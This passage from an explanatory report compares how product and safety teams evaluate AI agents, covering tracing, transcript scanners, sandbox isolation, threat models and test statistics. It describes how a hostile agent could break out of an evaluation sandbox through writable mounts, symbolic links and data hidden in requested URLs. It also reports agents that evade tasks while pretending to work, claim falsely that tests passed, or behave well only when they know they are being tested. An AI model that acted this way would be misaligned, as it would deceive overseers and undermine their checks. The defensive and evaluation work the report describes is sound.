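Teams can combine these tools more easily if the tools' records have the same structure. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, whether or not it uses AI. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's name, start and end times, and labelled values called attributes. A span can have a parent, so the spans from one request form a tree, called a trace.

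OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI standardise the labels. Attributes record the type of operation, the model's name (`gen_ai.request.model`), and the number of input and output tokens (`gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`). In the shipping example, the top span would be `invoke_agent`. It would contain a `chat` span in which the model asks to run a command, an `execute_tool` span for the command, and a second `chat` span for the answer. The conventions also define a record for an evaluation result, with the name of the test, the score and an explanation, so a grader's verdict can be stored with the trace.

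Shared labels let a company compare token use across models from different suppliers, or change its observability platform without rewriting its application. But adoption is uneven. Phoenix receives traces through OpenTelemetry but uses its own attribute names, called OpenInference, so importing its traces still requires some translation.

The conventions suit operations engineers better than safety evaluators. They recommend leaving out the text of prompts and replies unless the developer opts in, because it may contain personal data. A trace without text can show that an agent ran six commands in 40 seconds, which helps someone investigating a slow service, but not whether the fourth command switched off a security check. The conventions also don't describe the files in the sandbox before and after the run, so an evaluator who wants to check the outcome needs a separate record.

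### Where the tools meet

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* is a tool for finding patterns in agent transcripts. It reads Inspect's logs and can also import traces from LangSmith, Phoenix, Pydantic's Logfire, MLflow, Weights & Biases' Weave and Claude Code. An engineer writes a scanner, a function that takes a transcript and returns a result, and Scout applies it to thousands of transcripts. One of Meridian's examples searches an agent's messages for "password", "secret" and "token". A support team could use it to find leaked customer credentials, and a safety team to find agents that had come across credentials and might have used them.

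UK AISI worked with Meridian on Scout to help people in AI safety and security. Scout's importers bring in traces from product tools, which suggests that at least some of these people want to examine them. The traces mostly move from product tools into Scout, which doesn't show that many product teams have adopted it.

Inspect can also run Harbor tasks, including Terminal-Bench, through a Meridian package called Inspect Harbor. UK AISI lists the package among Inspect's extensions, along with OpenBench, a set of benchmarks from the AI chip company Groq, and a connection to Weights & Biases. In data science, tidyverse's *Agent solvers* describes how an evaluation package for the programming language R uses Inspect's connection to Claude Code and Codex so that its users can compare those agents with their own. This may be partly because the company behind the tidyverse is Allaire's old firm,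 RStudio, under a new name.

The methods most closely tied to safety are mostly outside Inspect's core. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists separate packages for cyber evaluations, testing alignment hypotheses, and experiments on monitoring and controlling AI systems. A product engineer can use Inspect without any of them, which suggests that its basic design doesn't depend on a threat model.

Apollo Research is the best-known organization to have switched to Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Apollo dropped its internal framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. It cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", namely secure sandboxes for agents and interpretability tooling. This example gives limited support to the case for a single discipline, because Apollo moved from one safety framework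 to another, and the usual set-up of the product platforms lacks the secure sandboxes that were part of its reason for switching. UK AISI also chose the testimonial to promote its own software.

The Playbook is a guide to the infrastructure around a framework like Inspect, in five layers. "Evaluate" covers the framework, "Isolate" covers running tests safely, and "Connect" covers auditing calls to model providers and controlling their cost. "Run" covers researchers' machines, data and computing power, and "Scale" covers hosting the largest openly available models on supercomputers. A bank with an internal AI team would need its own version of "Connect" and "Run". METR has built its own cloud platform on Inspect, so its infrastructure engineers also have to maintain those layers.

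### Checking a scanner against human labels

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) describes a method for studying transcripts with Scout. The researchers work at UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR, Meridian, RAND, Princeton and Cambridge. The seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results.

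Their running example began with disappointing scores on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. They had run each challenge ten times and wanted to know whether they could trust the results. They removed incomplete runs from a larger archive to build a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models, then read some of the low-scoring ones. In several, the agent had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway.

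The first scanner was the simplest one, a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different words. This narrowed the question from whether the evaluation had worked to how often agents had refused, and it showed that the scanning required a language model.

The new scanner sorted agents' behavior under four labels: making an honest attempt, refusing at first but then making progress, avoiding the task without admitting it, and refusing throughout. Dubois and colleagues tested the scanner on 10 transcripts and then on 20. It sometimes started solving the hacking challenge instead of grading the agent's attempt, so they changed the prompt to make its job clearer.

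To validate a scanner, the evaluator has people label a sample of transcripts and compares their labels with the scanner's. The sample should cover passes, failures, uncertain cases and every label. It should also include transcripts the scanner didn't flag, because otherwise nobody will find the cases it missed. One careful person can label something objective, such as whether a command succeeded, but subjective qualities such as harmfulness need several people, who ideally haven't seen the scanner's answers.

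For the refusal scanner, the validation set had 400 transcripts. The scanner chose the same label as the human in 99.0% of cases, which would mean about four disagreements. On the simpler question of whether the agent refused at all, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The formula gives a low score if either precision or recall is low, so a scanner can't score well by flagging everything. At a score of 0.998, both must be at least about 99.5%.

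These figures are excellent, but the validation behind them has weaknesses. A single researcher labelled the data, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. After reviewing the results, the team widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and blamed the task or the container, then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. A fresh set would have been a harder test. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but reports scores for Sonnet 4, which matters because Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the whole validation whenever the model changes.

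A product engineer would recognise nearly all of this. hamel.dev's advice on checking LLM judges involves the same comparison, and Dubois and colleagues include signals for chatbots, such as excessive agreement with the user. But product and safety teams would use the results differently. A product team would fix a needless refusal as a defect, while a team evaluating dangerous capabilities might rerun the trial with more elicitation before believing the low score.

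Validating a scanner is harder when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. Dubois and colleagues suggest scanning more transcripts, starting with a broader scanner and reviewing what it flags, or making synthetic examples. Even these remedies might not have been enough for co-author Alexandra Souly's sabotage study, since a scanner that recognises synthetic sabotage may still miss real sabotage.

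### Treating the tested agent as untrusted

UK AISI's sandboxing protocol grades isolation separately for tools, host and network. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that tool isolation covers which tools the model can use and whether it can run code, host isolation covers what stops the model from escaping to the computer that runs the sandbox, and network isolation covers which outside systems it can contact. Evaluators can withhold tools altogether when the model only has to answer questions. A hacking test requires a shell and something to attack, so containment depends more on host and network isolation. UK AISI intends the protocol to help a senior owner and a technical lead decide case by case, and it offers virtual machines for the riskiest evaluations.

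Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, which keeps the agent away from the grading code. But files and results have to come back out, and an agent that controls the sandbox also controls their contents. Inspect's October 2026 releases blocked several ways an agent could exploit this.

The October 14 release concerned mounts, which are folders on the host that also appear inside a container. If an agent can write to a mounted folder, it can change files outside its sandbox. UK AISI describes how a malicious agent could rewrite the configuration file in a mounted folder and give later trials more privileges than the evaluator intended. The agent could also plant a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, exposing parts of the host that nobody meant to share. Inspect now blocks writable mounts in Docker sandboxes unless the evaluator turns on a setting with "unsafe"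 in its name.

A day later, UK AISI changed how Inspect reads files from Docker. Previously, reading a file could involve unpacking an archive on the host. The agent controlled the archive's contents, so it could have used this to fill the host's disk.

The October 28 release dealt with links again. Inspect had been reading files with Docker's special privileges, so if an agent replaced its log with a link to a protected file, Inspect could follow the link and read what the agent couldn't. Reads now use the permissions of the sandbox's ordinary user by default. Some sandbox add-ons, including the one for Kubernetes, didn't yet support reading as a named user, so evaluators who relied on such an add-on would lose their recordings of human baseline sessions until it added support. UK AISI made the change anyway and called it "deliberate security tightening". The same release stopped agents'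 commands from bypassing transcript recording, which protects the evidence rather than the host.

Counted by entry, most of that month's changes were unrelated to hostile agents and would be familiar to any product team. They added support for new models, sped up log storage and fixed scoring errors, including one that gave full marks when the target normalised to an empty string.

METR is stricter about network access. Its *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes Hawk, METR's platform for running Inspect. Hawk divides each evaluation into a trusted runner, which calls the model, and an untrusted sandbox, which never receives a model key. The sandbox can't reach the internet by default, and METR requires cyber evaluations to keep this block unless the work explicitly calls for access. Evaluators can also block the agent from reaching a container that holds hidden tests.

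At Hawk's strict level, the evaluator lists the websites that an agent may contact, and in most cases the agent may only read from them. It can copy code from GitHub, for example, but can't upload any. METR points out that this doesn't stop an agent from smuggling information out in the address of a page it requests. Human baselining requires people to log in to the container from outside, so Hawk opens a port for them at the standard level and rejects human evaluations at the strict level.

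### How far product tools provide isolation

Product agents also run code that nobody has reviewed, so their developers have good reason to isolate them. Docker now sells developers much of the isolation a safety evaluator would want. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes sandboxes that give each coding agent its own microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of the operating system). Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, and an attacker who exploits a flaw in it may escape the container. In this respect, Docker's product is stricter than Inspect's default containers. It is also stricter than many of the sandboxes at Hawk's standard level, which have no such isolation unless someone turns it on.

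Docker also restricts the network and keeps credentials outside the sandbox. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends a similar set-up to the university's developers. When a developer signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the login token stays on the host. METR separates the agent from its model key for much the same reason.

The defaults differ where the developer wants the agent's work to leave the sandbox. In direct mode, Docker gives the agent write access to the developer's project folder, an arrangement Inspect now blocks. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants the edits to appear in the project. Docker's clone mode is closer to Inspect's approach because it makes the original read-only and gives the agent a private copy. Supported agents also share a writable store of skills unless the developer opts out, so one agent's changes can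 reach agents in other sandboxes. That may be convenient at work, but it would let one evaluation trial affect the next.

OpenAI also offers sandboxes to product developers, in beta. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* presents them mainly as a place for an agent to work with large sets of documents, run commands and resume a job later. Evaluators usually want a clean start rather than a resumed job.

Product engineers can buy strong isolation, but they usually have to add it to their evaluation platform themselves. An engineer who has done this well would already understand much of UK AISI's protocol. When UK AISI published its toolkit in August 2025, its main concern was that agents would accidentally damage infrastructure, which also worries product teams.

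Product work prepares engineers less well for tests in which the agent's task is to escape. In March 2026, UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of their containers. An engineer running such a test has to leave one barrier weak enough to attack and put another behind it that will hold if the agent gets through the first.

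## How each kind of team decides what to test

Product teams mostly decide what to test by studying past failures. Teams that test for dangerous capabilities usually can't do this because the worst harms they worry about have never happened, so they start by working out how those harms could happen.

### Reading failures and counting them

In their guide on hamel.dev, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach error analysis as a routine. The team collects about 100 varied transcripts, and an expert who understands the users reads at least 30 of them, making free-form notes on anything that went wrong. Husain and Shankar advise against writing scoring criteria first, because reviewers working through a checklist overlook problems that aren't on it. Reading transcripts also changes reviewers' idea of good work. For example, a support agent may pass refund requests to a human exactly as company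 policy requires, and the reviewer may realise only after several conversations that this frustrates customers.

To read faster, the reviewer notes the first failure in each transcript, since later ones often follow from it, and doesn't stop to look for its cause. The reviewer also records problems that aren't the model's fault. If an agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer notes the missing link even if the agent had no way to fetch one.

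The team then groups the notes into types of failure and counts each type. A language model can help with the grouping. Once the reviewer has read the first 30 transcripts, the model can also search the rest for similar cases, as long as a person accepts or rejects each one. Its guesses could bias the reviewer if it started earlier. The team stops reviewing when further transcripts no longer reveal new types of failure or change the existing ones. This rule suits common failures, but a failure that affects one session in a thousand will probably be missing from 100 transcripts. A team that cares about such rare failures has to look for clues, such as repeated retries or unusually long sessions.

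Only some failures need an automated test. Many happen because the prompt doesn't tell the agent what is wanted, and the team can fix those by editing it. Simple code checks take little effort to write, so they are worth adding for most of the other failures that code can detect. An LLM judge needs labelled examples and weekly maintenance, so Husain and Shankar reserve judges for failures that remain after the obvious fixes and that the team expects to work on repeatedly. The team repeats the review on at least 100 new transcripts, typically every two to four weeks, and adds any new types of failure to its tests.

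Husain and Shankar have spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their own projects. They tell other teams to expect to put most of their effort into understanding failures rather than building automated checks. Both teach evaluation for a living, so an ordinary team probably spends less.

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small set of tests can detect. The tasks can come from developers' manual checks, the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude chatbot, it included both questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind might have led to a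 chatbot that searched for almost everything.

The two guides disagree about whether to write tests before anything has failed. Anthropic recommends building tests for planned abilities that the agent doesn't yet have, so the team can quickly see whether a new model has them. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this. They argue that nobody can foresee all the ways a language model will go wrong, and that tests for imagined errors waste effort. They make an exception for clear constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor.

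Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because Anthropic mostly wants teams to define success in advance, while Husain and Shankar mostly warn against guessing at failures. A team that works on a video editor can say what a good edit is before it has seen a bad one. Safety evaluators, however, have to write tests for failures they have only imagined. If Husain and Shankar are right about how easily this wastes effort, safety evaluators need some other way to choose which possible failures to test.

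### Starting from a harm

Safety evaluators use a threat model to decide what to test. Taken together, the published frameworks of the large AI companies describe a method with about six stages. The team names an actor and a harm, lists the steps the actor would take to cause that harm, finds the step where AI help would matter most, and builds a safe stand-in for that step. It then decides in advance what result would change a decision, and states what the stand-in leaves out.

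The choice of harms comes first. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability closely if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- Someone can identify a plausible path from the ability to the harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for harm.
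- The harm would be severe.
- The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with earlier tools, such as those of 2021.
- People would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to repair it.

The last two criteria largely rule out error analysis, because a team has no past cases of a new harm to count and can't wait for cases of an irreparable one to accumulate. Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A threat model also gives a team grounds for leaving something out. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list for further study, partly because fully studying their development requires access to classified information. It dropped political persuasion from the framework and handles it through other policies.

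Which tests are worth building depends partly on who is assumed to be misusing the model. OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons concerns novices with a basic technical background. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for known weapons and uses someone with an undergraduate science degree as its example. For novel weapons, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and asks whether a model could replace a specialist with expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. Clear explanations of textbook biology might help the novice a lot but barely help the PhDs, so one set of questions can't cover both.

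Both companies also use a fixed date for comparison. OpenAI compares the novice's chances with those of a novice using the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares the well-resourced team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the previous one and find only a small increase in danger each time, even if the total increase had become large.

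The next two steps, listing the stages of an attack and finding the most important one, are easiest to follow in cyber security. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa, Flynn and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind identified seven typical patterns of attack from more than 12,000 real cases of people using AI in cyber attacks. For each pattern, they looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill, and they built 50 challenges to test AI models on different stages. Bottlenecks matter because many more people could carry out an attack if a model took over a stage that used to require a rare expert, whereas speeding up a stage that was already easy changes little.

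A product engineer has probably done something similar. Husain and Shankar recommend a table that counts, for each failed session, the last step that worked and the first that didn't. In one of their examples, an agent fails 12 times between writing a database query and running it, and twice between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry, so the team looks at the query first. The safety engineer instead looks for the step where a human attacker would get stuck without the agent. Rodriguez and colleagues could also work partly from past cases, as a product team would, because people already use AI in cyber attacks. Biological threat models have to rely far more on what experts think would happen.

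Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its thresholds for severe risk, called Critical Capability Levels, from this kind of analysis. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to a severe harm, then defines the threshold as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm.

Testers use substitute tasks to measure those abilities because they can't carry out the harm itself. For biology, OpenAI has domain experts write questions about five stages of making and using a weapon, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work, and also tests whether a system can operate relevant tools. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best settings and scaffolds available, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do when others use it.

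### Fixing the decision in advance

A threshold is more useful if a team chooses it before seeing the score. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which are scores that may mean a model has become dangerous. If a model scores above one, a panel called the Safety Advisory Group considers the result along with the other evidence and can ask for deeper studies. The panel then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject.

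Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google investigates and usually applies safeguards. If it judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it is sensible when the first threshold was too cautious, but it also gives a company that wants to launch a model an easy way to avoid applying safeguards. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

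Anthropic is more doubtful about setting the required results in advance. It says it can't currently specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for a strong overall argument about safety instead. Two of its thresholds for automated research couldn't be tested with a single task and a pass mark. One is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the other is whether AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

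METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies capability thresholds as a common element of twelve developers' policies. Agreeing to have a threshold is much easier than choosing the score that shows a model has crossed it, and that choice seems to be the least settled step of the method.

Deciding whether a model has reached a risk threshold still takes judgement, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra shows. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to development at the "Critical" cyber level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra came close to that level. OpenAI had first said that Astra might reach it, then gathered more evidence and ran more tests. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded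 that Astra had reached the level. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. "Many" and "well-protected" are open to interpretation, so someone had to decide whether Astra's results fitted the description.

### One coding agent, two test suites

The two methods would produce quite different test suites for the same coding agent. In the table, the product suite follows the advice of Anthropic and of Husain and Shankar, and the safety suite follows the frameworks. The example uses a simple, invented threat model in which someone with basic technical training wants to steal data from a medium-sized company.

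| Choice | Product suite | Dangerous-capability suite |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Failures in sampled sessions, the bug tracker and the support queue | The hardest step in the threat model |
| Agent set-up | The version that customers will use | The highest settings, with the best tools and scaffold available |
| Safeguards | On, as they are for customers | Off as far as possible, with separate tests of the safeguards |
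| Budget for each trial | The time and money a customer would accept | The time and money a determined attacker could spend |
| Grader | The project's own tests, code checks on the transcript and an LLM judge for readability | Code that looks for a hidden string, plus people who read transcripts |
| Meaning of a pass | The agent did what the developer wanted | The agent may be able to do the hardest step of an attack |
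| Threshold | Tasks it already handles still pass at close to 100% | A result chosen before the run, such as solving any task in the hardest group |
| Reader of the result | The product team, which decides whether to ship a change | A safety panel and the company's leaders, who decide on safeguards and release |

Suppose the product team reads 100 sessions. In 14 of them, the agent says all tests pass although it hasn't run them since its last edit. In nine, it changes files unrelated to the bug, and in two it uses an outdated library. The team starts with the false claims because developers who catch one will stop trusting the agent. It first adds an instruction to the prompt, and if the problem continues, it writes tasks with a code check for a test run after the final edit. Anthropic usually advises grading the result rather than the steps, but here the failure is the false claim, and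 the fix itself may be good, so the grader has to examine the transcript.

The safety team starts with the steps the thief must take to steal the data: choose a target, find a way in, reach the data and copy it unnoticed. Security specialists judge that the thief would probably get stuck on finding a way in, so engineers set up an isolated copy of ordinary business software, plant a flaw in it and hide a string that the agent can reach only by exploiting the flaw.

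This stand-in is easier than a real attack because nobody is watching the network or trying to throw the agent out, and because the agent starts with the information that there is a flaw to find, which a real attacker wouldn't have. The test also leaves out the thief, who might notice that the agent was making no progress and suggest another approach, and that could make it harder. The agent could therefore pass and still be unable to break into a real company, or fail and still be able to help someone who was trying to. Readers need to know this, so the report has to list these differences along with the score.

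Some tasks could belong in both suites. Many customers would like a coding agent that finds security flaws in their own software, so the product team might use the same planted flaw and welcome a higher score. The two teams could use an identical trial and grader, but they would differ on how much money to spend on each attempt and whom to tell about the result.

An alignment evaluation of the coding agent would need a different threat model, in which the agent itself is the actor. OpenAI treats a malicious user and a misaligned model as separate ways for harm to occur, and lists different safeguards for each. The tasks in an alignment test still come from the threat model, but the set-up is closer to the product column, because the tester wants to know what the agent would do in ordinary use, with its normal prompt, tools and budget. This is why Souly and colleagues worked so hard to imitate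 Claude Code.

### Users, experiments and human baselines

Tests are only useful if their results reflect what happens outside the test harness, and both kinds of team need a way to check this. Product teams can check against how users behave. The team behind GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, tested code completion by deleting functions from existing projects, having the model rewrite them and running the projects' own tests. According to hamel.dev, it also ran A/B tests that tracked whether users accepted Copilot's suggestions and kept the code afterwards. The A/B tests would pick up suggestions that passed every project test but still annoyed developers.

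Anthropic points out that A/B tests take days or weeks, require enough traffic, and cover only the changes that a company actually releases. The tests also give little insight into why one version did better. But they measure the outcomes that matter to the product team, among the people it cares about, and the team can run another test next month.

Safety teams can't observe real attackers in this way, so some run uplift trials. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without access to an AI model, then compare how well the two groups do on a safe version of a dangerous task. Statistically, this is an A/B test, so Docket AI's ideal applicant would understand most of the design on a first reading.

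The best example so far shows how hard it is to get a clear answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks. In the group with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. With groups of equal size, that is about four people against five. Combining the results of the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the help might have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely.

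Neither the first result nor the 1.4 justifies a conclusion about whether AI models are harmless. So few people finished the sequence that one or two lucky participants would have reversed the order of the groups, and the interval includes both no effect and a worrying one. The models also date from mid-2025, so even a precise answer would have applied to systems that companies have since replaced.

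A product team with an inconclusive A/B test can often leave it running for another week. To extend their trial, Hong and colleagues would have needed more volunteers, laboratory time and supervision. OpenAI lists laboratory studies among its "deep dives", the expensive investigations it uses to check its automated tests, so most releases will depend on the automated tests. Uplift trials also measure a stand-in, whereas A/B tests measure real use. Completing harmless laboratory tasks under supervision is quite different from building a weapon in secret, and nobody can run a trial to measure the difference.

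Human baselines are cheaper and more common, and METR uses them to validate its tests. Like a reference solution, they show that a task is possible, but they also show how hard it is. METR uses the time people take on tasks to express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate.

METR lacks measured human times for many of its longest tasks and has to estimate them, because a single attempt at a week-long task costs a week of an expert's pay and one attempt is not enough for a reliable average. But the long tasks matter most for judging the strongest models. If METR estimates 40 hours for a task that would really take a person 20, a model that completes it looks more capable than it is, even if the harness recorded the trial accurately.

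METR's tasks have also had more ordinary problems, including a bug that an engineer could have found and fixed without any knowledge of threat models. Anthropic describes several tasks that told the agent to reach a certain score, although the grader required it to exceed that score. Claude followed the instructions and lost marks, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

### Why safety teams keep tasks secret

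Safety teams often keep some or all of their tasks secret, partly because some tests are dangerous to publish. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons would have to identify the steps experts consider hardest and include correct answers, so it could serve as a study guide. OpenAI publishes summaries of its results but reserves the right to redact them for safety or to protect its intellectual property.

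Publishing a test can also spoil it. Language models learn from text on the internet, so a later model may have seen a published task and its solution. In the worked example, an agent that remembered where the flaw was would pass without being able to find a new one, and the company might restrict a model that was less capable than it looked. In an alignment evaluation, a model that has read about a scenario may recognise it and behave well only during the test, making it look safer than it is. Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

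Product teams also have tasks they can't publish, usually because the tasks contain customers' data. Husain and Shankar suggest asking some customers for permission to read their sessions, working with experts who already have access, or removing personal details before storing the transcript. A product engineer from a hospital or a bank would therefore be used to working with transcripts that few colleagues may see. The hospital restricts access to protect its patients' privacy, whereas a safety team also does so to keep the model from seeing the test.

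Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a secret test. Anthropic could point out the faults in Terminal-Bench and CORE-Bench only because it could examine their tasks. A secret test with similar faults might go uncorrected for years. The companies partly make up for this by giving selected outsiders access. Anthropic aims to have independent experts review its risk reports, and OpenAI will work with outside testers when it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

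### Threat modelling outside AI safety

Threat modelling is much older than safety evaluation jobs, though it seems to be the skill most specific to them, and no product job in the earlier comparison required it. In 1999, two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, introduced STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that developers should consider when designing software, such as someone pretending to be another user or tampering with data. In 2011, researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin described a cyber attack as a "kill chain" of seven stages, so that defenders could look for the best places to break it. A security engineer who has used either method would find the first half of the safety method familiar.

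Product teams also test for abuse. An online shop with a support agent has to worry about customers falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived. Its engineers can name the actor and the harm, list the steps of the fraud, and work out that it pays only if one person can open many accounts. They might then test whether the agent will refund a customer whose identity it hasn't checked. Husain and Shankar recommend this kind of test because an agent can call the right tool with the right details and still be wrong if the user never approved the action or the system skipped a required check.

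METR has recognised the overlap in its hiring. One of its older advertisements, for engineers to build tests of dangerous capabilities, lists subject expertise relevant to threat models as a bonus, including cyber security, cybercrime, fraud and banks' identity checks on customers. It also says that experience designing coursework or work tests for humans may be useful. Someone from a payments company's fraud team could plausibly have several of these kinds of experience.

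Threat modelling isn't unique to AI safety, although it is less common in product evaluation than in security. The more important difference is how a team finds out that its threat model is wrong. Husain and Shankar warn product teams against focusing too much on hypothetical errors, and want them to trigger an error at least once before building a test for it. The shop's engineers can do this by trying to cheat their own support agent. They will also see the refund bill at the end of the quarter, and can change their threat model if most of the fraud turns out to come from stolen gift cards.

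Safety teams get some feedback of this kind in cyber security. Google tries to learn from incidents after release, and Rodriguez and colleagues could check their attack patterns against real cases. For biological weapons, a team can check individual steps with experts or in a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, but it can't check the whole path. OpenAI accepts that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred. If those safeguards work, the harm still won't occur, and the threat model will remain untested. A fraud specialist who joined such a team would already know how to build a threat model, but might never find out whether the model was right.

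## What the statistics demand of each kind of test

A 5% pass rate would be terribly low for a customer-support agent, but it could be alarmingly high on a test of whether a model can break into a company's network, because an attacker can keep trying. Product and safety teams may calculate the rate in the same way, but they need different amounts of data to support their claims about it.

### One success or no failures

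Anthropic recommends two measures for agents whose results vary from run to run. The first, pass@k, is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* trials of a task. The second, pass^k, is the probability that it succeeds in all *k*. If each trial is independent and succeeds with probability *p*:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

Suppose a support agent handles a refund correctly 75% of the time. Its chance of handling three in a row correctly is 0.75³, or about 42%, so a customer who needs three refunds is more likely than not to run into a mistake. Even an agent with a 99% success rate has only a 37% chance of handling 100 refunds without a mistake.

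An attacker needs only one success. If a model breaks into a system in 5% of trials, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent trials is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

Both formulas apply to a single task, so putting a benchmark's average score into them can give the wrong answer. A model that averages 5% might succeed one time in 20 against every target, or every time against one target in 20 and never against the rest. In the second case, 100 more tries at any of the other targets would all fail. Calculating pass@k or pass^k for each task and then averaging the results avoids this error.

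Safety evaluators often publish something close to pass@k. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* counts the challenges that OpenAI's model solved "at least once", which came to 19 of 197 in the hardest suite. More tries can only raise this count, so it means little without the number of tries per challenge. Product evaluators have more reason to measure how consistently a model succeeds. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment to the US standards agency NIST, Princeton researchers draw on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models to argue that evaluators should make reliability an objective in its own right, alongside accuracy.

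### Detecting a regression

A regression suite compares two versions of a product. Suppose the old version passes 95% of tasks and a change has reduced this to 90%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none.

A pass-or-fail score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 for the old version and 0.09 for the new one. If each version runs on its own *n* independent tasks, the difference between their average scores has variance 0.1375/*n*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in the measured difference.

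At the 5% level, the team treats a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because random error pushes the measurement down as often as up. Raising the chance to 80% requires another 0.84 standard errors. The fall of 0.05 therefore has to equal 2.80 standard errors:

$$0.05 = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{0.1375}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.1375}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

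So the team needs about 430 tasks per version, far more than the 20 to 50 that Anthropic suggests starting with. By the same formula, a team with 50 tasks per version can reliably detect a drop from 95% to about 76%. That may be enough for a new agent, but it offers little protection for a mature one.

Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number. With separate sets of tasks, one version may happen to get the easier ones, and pairing removes this source of error. Let *b* be the share of tasks that only the old version passes and *c* the share that only the new version passes. The fall in the pass rate is *b* − *c*, and the variance of the difference on one task is

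$$b + c - (b-c)^2$$

If *b* is 6% and *c* is 1%, the variance is 0.0675 and the team needs about 210 tasks. If the two versions' results are unrelated, *b* is 9.5%, *c* is 4.5% and the team again needs 430 tasks. Pairing helps because two versions of an agent tend to fail the same tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of this calculation that also covers repeated trials. In its main example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, even with pairing. Anthropic eventually found a drop of about that size in Claude Code, after its first tests had shown nothing.

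Repeating each task helps up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repeats would only bring it down to about 6.6, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions are in the test.

Teams that run the suite on every change will also get false alarms. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, about one harmless change in 40 will show a statistically significant fall. Docket AI's engineer, whose tests block bad changes, would have to decide whether to rerun the suite before blocking a colleague's change.

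### Tasks that fail together

The 430 tasks also have to be independent, but real tasks often come in groups. For example, an agent that can't install the software for one customer's project will fail every task from that project.

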